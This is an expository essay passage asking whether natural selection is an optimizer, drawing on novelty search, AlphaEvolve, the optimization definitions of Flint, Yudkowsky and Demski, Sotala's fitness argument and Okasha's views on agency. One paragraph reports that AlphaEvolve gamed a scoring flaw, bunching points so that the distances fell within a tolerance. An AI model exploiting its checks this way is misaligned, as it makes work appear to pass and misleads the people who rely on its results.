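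Novelty search still uses a score, and the programmer still has to decide which differences count. Final position was a helpful choice for a maze because a robot can end up in only a limited range of places, and the goal is one of them. If Lehman and Stanley had rewarded unusual wheel movements, robots could have spun in endless new ways near the entrance. The method did much worse when they opened the outer wall, since robots could then keep finding new positions outside the maze.

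In novelty search, a behaviour's score falls as it becomes more common, so candidates have no fixed ranking. This resembles negative frequency-dependent selection in nature, where a type does better when it is rare. Lehman and colleagues list this form of selection among the forces that lead living things to diverge. In nature, however, rarity helps only when something makes it an advantage, such as a predator that looks for the common type, whereas novelty search rewards any measured difference, even a useless one.

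### Language models as a source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, evolves computer programs using large language models, which are trained on text and can write code. A user supplies a starting program and a procedure for scoring it. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model, which generates changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new program and adds the promising ones to the database, where they can become parents of later programs.

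AlphaEvolve found a program that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, using a procedure that also works on larger matrices block by block. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the previous best of this kind, needed 49. Google says that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported giving AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It also found flaws in their scoring. In one geometry problem, certain distances between points had to be equal, but the scoring code allowed a tiny error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so the distances differed by less than that error.

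AlphaEvolve copies natural selection by keeping a population of programs, passing on their code with changes, and giving better programs more offspring. It also divides the programs into partly separate groups, which preserves variety much as Wright's isolated populations might. But its database can supply an old program as a parent long after better ones have appeared, so a program does not have to survive to reproduce.

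AlphaEvolve differs most from biology in how variation arises. Natural mutations arise regardless of need, but AlphaEvolve's language model was trained on a great deal of human code and is given earlier programs, their scores and a request for an improvement. Many of its suggestions still fail, so the system needs selection, but they are far more likely to help than random changes to a program's text, most of which would stop it from running.

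## Whether a population meets definitions of optimization

Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, a natural population has no scoring rule that shows what it optimizes, so calling it an optimizer requires a definition that applies to its behaviour alone. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, have proposed several definitions, but according to *Defining optimization*, an overview of the problem, the field has not yet accepted any of them as the formal definition.

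### Reliable movement towards a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. The definition applies to the system as a whole, so it does not require separating an optimizer from what it optimizes.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and adjusting it so that its square gets closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. The basin has limits, although Flint writes that any starting number will do. His program ends at −1.414 if it starts at −1, and it fails on very large numbers. A satellite does not qualify, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.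 A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but cannot return a drop that is already outside.

The asexual population whose two types have fitnesses of 3 and 4 is an optimizing system by Flint's definition if the target is any population in which the better type makes up at least 99 per cent. The population reaches this target from every mixture that contains the better type, so those mixtures form the basin. If someone kills nine tenths of the better type after seven generations, when its share is 88 per cent, its share drops to 43 per cent and then rises again. This sets the population back by eight generations. The population leaves the basin only if someone kills every member of the better type.

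However, the definition does not mention fitness. The population of hawks and doves also qualifies, because it returns to half hawks after any disturbance that leaves some of each. But its mean payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.5 as hawks increase from 25 to 50 per cent of the population.

When types beat one another in a circle, as in the toxin cycle, whether the population passes the test depends on the payoffs. Suppose each of three types gains as much growth from the type it beats as it loses to the type that beats it. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares then stays constant. A population with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, whose product is 0.03, keeps circling through mixtures with that product. If a disturbance moves it to 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the product falls to 0.018 and the population stays on a new, wider loop. Like the satellite, it fails the test because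 it does not return to its original loop. If each type instead gains more than it loses, the population spirals in to equal shares and passes.

A population can also meet Flint's definition while it keeps cycling, because he allows the target to be a limit cycle, a loop of states that the system repeats indefinitely. His example is a satellite in orbit, which contradicts his earlier judgment about satellites. In the usual mathematical sense, a limit cycle is stable if nearby states converge to it. A population that returned to the same loop after a disturbance would therefore qualify, with the whole loop as its target.

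A changing environment raises a different problem. Peppered moth populations that had darkened in sooty Britain became lighter again after pollution fell. If the target is a population of mostly dark moths, the population reached it and then left it. Flint suggests that one could limit the claim to a stated period, although he was thinking of systems that run out of power. The moth population meets the definition if the claim is limited to the sooty decades.

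One could also include the trees in the system and make the target any state in which at least 90 per cent of the moths match them. A change in the trees' colour is then a disturbance, and the moth population recovers if it has time. Suppose the ratio of matching to non-matching moths grows by 20 per cent per generation. If the trees change colour every 20 generations, the share of matching moths can swing between 14 and 86 per cent and never reach the target. If they change every 100 generations, the share can swing more widely and stay within the target for about the last 38 generations of each period.

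A commenter in an online discussion of Flint's definition described a colleague's attempt to apply it to all life on a planet. The basin contains every arrangement of matter that counts as living, and the target contains the arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly constant. For example, a predator that becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey also dies out, and the remaining species settle into a balance.

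Steady population numbers require only a mean absolute fitness of about 1, so this target is not maximal fitness. Even the predator's extinction counts as movement towards the target. The colleague recognized this and stressed that the definition does not imply "best".

A target as loose as this also makes the test too easy. A table of moving billiard balls would pass if the target were "all balls at rest somewhere", because the balls reach that state after almost any nudge. Flint rejects the table because a nudge to one ball changes where they all stop. *Defining optimization* describes the extreme case, in which someone declares that whatever happened was the target all along. To avoid this, one has to choose the target beforehand and show that it is much smaller than the basin. Flint doesn't say how much smaller, and another commenter asked whether one state fewer would be enough.

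A later review, posted with Flint's essay, points out that his optimizing systems are what mathematicians already call systems with attractors. The reviewer mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent, in the reviewer's sense, can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's definition also covers much simpler systems, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, so a population that meets the definition may have no more of a goal than the ball does.

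### Optimization measured in bits

Yudkowsky measures the amount of optimization instead. In *Optimization* (2008), he starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes. He then counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and divides by the total number. The smaller this fraction, the more optimization took place. In bits, the amount is

log₂(total number of outcomes / number that rank at least as high)

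Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, and 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

The machine with three switches can also represent a fitness landscape, with its eight settings as genotypes and its outputs as fitness values. The last column shows the result for a farmer who considers the organism a weed and so ranks less fit genotypes higher.

| Genotype reached | Fitness | Genotypes at least as fit | Bits, ranked by fitness | Bits, farmer's ranking |
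|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 6 | 1 of 8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 011 | 5 | 2 of 8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 2.0 |

A population stuck on the lower peak, 100, still scores 1.4 bits when outcomes are ranked by fitness. Yudkowsky likewise separates "optimized" from "optimal" with the example of a Toyota Corolla. Better cars are possible, but nearly every other arrangement of its atoms would not be a car. Papkou and colleagues measured a landscape of 262,144 gene versions, on which reaching the fittest version would score 18 bits. About 93 per cent of the versions did not work, so even the least fit working version scores nearly 4 bits.

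The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose a population of 1,000 ends up with 990 members of the fitter of two types. If every possible share is equally likely beforehand, about one outcome in a hundred is at least as good, which gives 6.6 bits. If a coin toss decides each organism's type, the same outcome scores about 922 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizing action. For a population, the natural default is what mutation and drift would produce without selection. That default depends on the starting point, because a population that starts on a fitness peak may stay there for some time even without selection.

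Measuring optimization in bits requires someone to rank the possible outcomes, and the measure is worthless if they choose the ranking after seeing the result. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would score 30 bits if it were declared the best afterwards. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes using part of the evidence to infer what a process favours, then checking whether this predicts the rest. Biologists can do this by measuring the growth of different genotypes in separate cultures before they let a mixed population evolve.

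Yudkowsky adds that describing a process as optimization is useful only if no simpler description predicts the outcome as well. For example, we can predict the tosses of a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it wants to land heads. For two types with fixed fitnesses, the update rule already gives their shares in every generation, so calling the process optimization doesn't improve the prediction. The description does help on the fitness landscape that Papkou and colleagues studied. Most simulated populations reached a high peak whichever mutations came first, so someone who predicted high fitness without following the individual steps would usually have been right.

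If three alleles beat each other in a circle, they have no consistent ranking, and Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can interpret their cycling as optimization. *Order-theoretic optimization* states the same requirement formally: if *a* ranks below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* must rank below *c*. The three alleles therefore can't be ranked by which beats which, but mixtures of them can still be ranked in other ways. In the cycle that spirals inwards, the product of the three alleles' shares rises until the shares are equal. Ranked by this product, the population becomes more optimized, but only in the sense that the mixture becomes more even.

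The number of bits doesn't measure effort. A laboratory that tested all 262,144 versions of the gene and kept the best would score the same 18 bits as a population that reached it after a few mutations. Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the bits by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by that standard, because engineers need far less time and material than a global ecosystem does.

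### Trying options out or acting once

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process tries out many options, compares the results and keeps a good one. A control process has to act as events unfold and cannot try every action before choosing. Demski compares a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight and keeps turning towards the heat, with a searcher who can teleport anywhere and back, and can therefore visit many places before deciding where the target is.

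Organisms mostly have to control, because they usually cannot undo an action and try another. A fig wasp cannot lay the same brood again with more sons and compare the results. Some organisms also carry out selection in their heads. A chess player can imagine several moves and reject most of them, but can make only one on the board and cannot take it back.

Demski regards natural selection as an obvious case of selection in his sense, but some readers of his post disagreed. One argued that evolution looks more like control because it gets poor feedback on each variant, can reach only a few new variants from where it is, and cannot go back. It also works directly on living organisms instead of a model of them, and it has no final result separate from the process itself. The same reader conceded that evolution tests many variants in parallel.

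Both descriptions fit, but at different levels. Evolution tests different genotypes within a large population. For example, a very large population next to a fitness valley can produce many harmful mutants with almost no drop in its average fitness. The population as a whole, however, has only one history. Once the checkerspot butterflies in Nevada depended on plantain, they could not return to an earlier state and evolve differently.

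An evolutionary algorithm can return to an earlier state, because a programmer can save its population and restart it. One of Hubinger's co-authors suggested treating selection and control as two ways to analyse a system instead of two kinds of system. This approach suits evolution better than calling it one or the other.

### Whether fitness is the target or the measure

Flint's definition allows any target and Yudkowsky's allows any ranking, so neither establishes that selection optimizes fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that it does not, using a moth breeder as an example.

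A breeder has 100 moths and prefers light ones. The allele for light colour has a frequency of 0.6. Moths with two copies are light, moths with one are in between, and moths with none are dark, though other influences make some moths look lighter than others with the same number of copies. The breeder lets every moth that looks light enough reproduce, and each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene.

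| Copies of the light allele | Moths | Moths that breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| None | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele went from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele went from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's frequency has therefore risen to 0.675. If the moths mate at random and the breeder's taste stays the same, almost 84 per cent of the next generation will breed, compared with 80 per cent of this one. Mean fitness has therefore also risen, by exactly the additive genetic variance divided by the mean.

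Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that a breeder who selects for light moths is optimizing the moths' fitness. The fitness values only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favour the light allele, and whatever a breeder selects for will have the highest fitness by definition. The same equations apply if birds do the choosing, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimizes for particular traits, such as dark wings, and that the traits it optimizes for depend on the circumstances.

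Futuyma (2004) similarly writes that natural selection is a consistent difference in survival and reproduction, rather than something such differences cause. On that view, a fitness advantage is part of the process of selection and cannot also be a goal that explains it.

The first commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of these facts but replies that the traits natural selection favours are not arbitrary. Dark moths spread in sooty woods because they survive and reproduce better there, whereas the breeder decides on a colour first and then arranges who reproduces. Colour is a natural description of the breeder's goal. In the woods, however, the favoured colour changes with the trees, while the rule "leave more surviving copies" stays the same. The commenter therefore considers survival and reproduction closer to what natural selection optimizes than any particular colour.

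A change in the surroundings would test the two descriptions. If someone painted the breeder's cages black, the moths would keep getting lighter, because the breeder would still prefer light ones. If soot blackened a wood, the wild moths would get darker. "Selects for lightness" therefore predicts what happens in the cages but not in the wood, where it is more useful to know that birds eat the moths they can see. This favours the commenter, because the different colours have a common explanation that Sotala's list of changing traits leaves out.

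But the stable rule, "alleles that leave more copies become more common", is also true in the cages, and would be true even if the breeder chose moths by drawing lots. It predicts something only if one can estimate beforehand which moths will leave more copies, for example by counting how many of each colour the birds catch.

A rule can also stay the same without making any score rise, as the toxin cycle shows. The rule compares only the types present at the moment, so it provides an objective only if these comparisons fit into one consistent ranking. The condition that Metz and colleagues found guarantees such a ranking. Competing a population against its thawed ancestors, as in Lenski's experiment, is a practical check of whether it has improved by a fixed standard. Lenski's bacteria outcompete their ancestors, but in a toxin cycle a thawed ancestor might well beat its descendants.

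Sotala and the commenter also argued about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The commenter suggested that training might favour a tactic while opponents are weak and stop favouring it once they learn to counter it, although the aim is always to win. Sotala replied that bacteria in a toxin cycle are more like a program that its trainers reward first for winning and later for losing. This comparison doesn't work, because making toxin corresponds to a tactic and leaving offspring corresponds to winning, and selection never favours the bacteria that leave fewer offspring.

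Sotala makes a better argument by contrasting evolution with training a program to classify pictures. The person training the program can keep the same pictures and correct answers throughout. But other bacteria partly determine what counts as a good answer for a bacterium, and they change as it evolves.

### Organisms as agents, and natural selection as an agent

Biologists often write that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, or that natural selection "chose" spines. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates these two ways of speaking in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), as Robert A. Wilson explains in a review. The first, which Okasha calls type 1, treats an evolved organism as an agent with goals, while the second, type 2, treats natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha considers type 1 well grounded in many cases, but thinks type 2 is often an overstatement and causes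 confusion.

Biologists can treat an organism as an agent without implying that it has a mind. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, describes this as a useful way to understand how evolution shaped an organism's body or behaviour. This approach leaves open whether the organism really is an agent, and biologists do not usually treat the evolutionary process the same way.

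For type 1, Okasha requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. A cactus can meet this condition even if its population never gets near a fitness peak. A population can also climb steadily toward a peak while its members fail the condition because some of their genes work against the rest. Okasha finds no theoretical basis for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness, so he thinks biologists who explain traits as adaptations must justify doing so with evidence about the organisms.

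Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can serve as a strict test. If a single trait that evolved for another reason were enough to fail it, hardly any organism would pass, because genes such as meiotic drivers conflict with the rest of the body. But if some disunity is allowed, the condition no longer determines whether to treat the gene or the organism as the agent.

His example is the red fire ant. Workers that carry a certain allele kill queens that lack it, which they probably recognize by smell. One can describe the allele as an agent that eliminates its rival, or the worker as an agent that attacks certain queens. Wilson sees no need to treat the gene as the agent, since the whole ant carries out the attack. But the two descriptions give different answers if killing the queen helps the allele while harming the worker's other genes. The behaviour would then be well suited to spreading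 the allele but badly suited to raising the worker's inclusive fitness.
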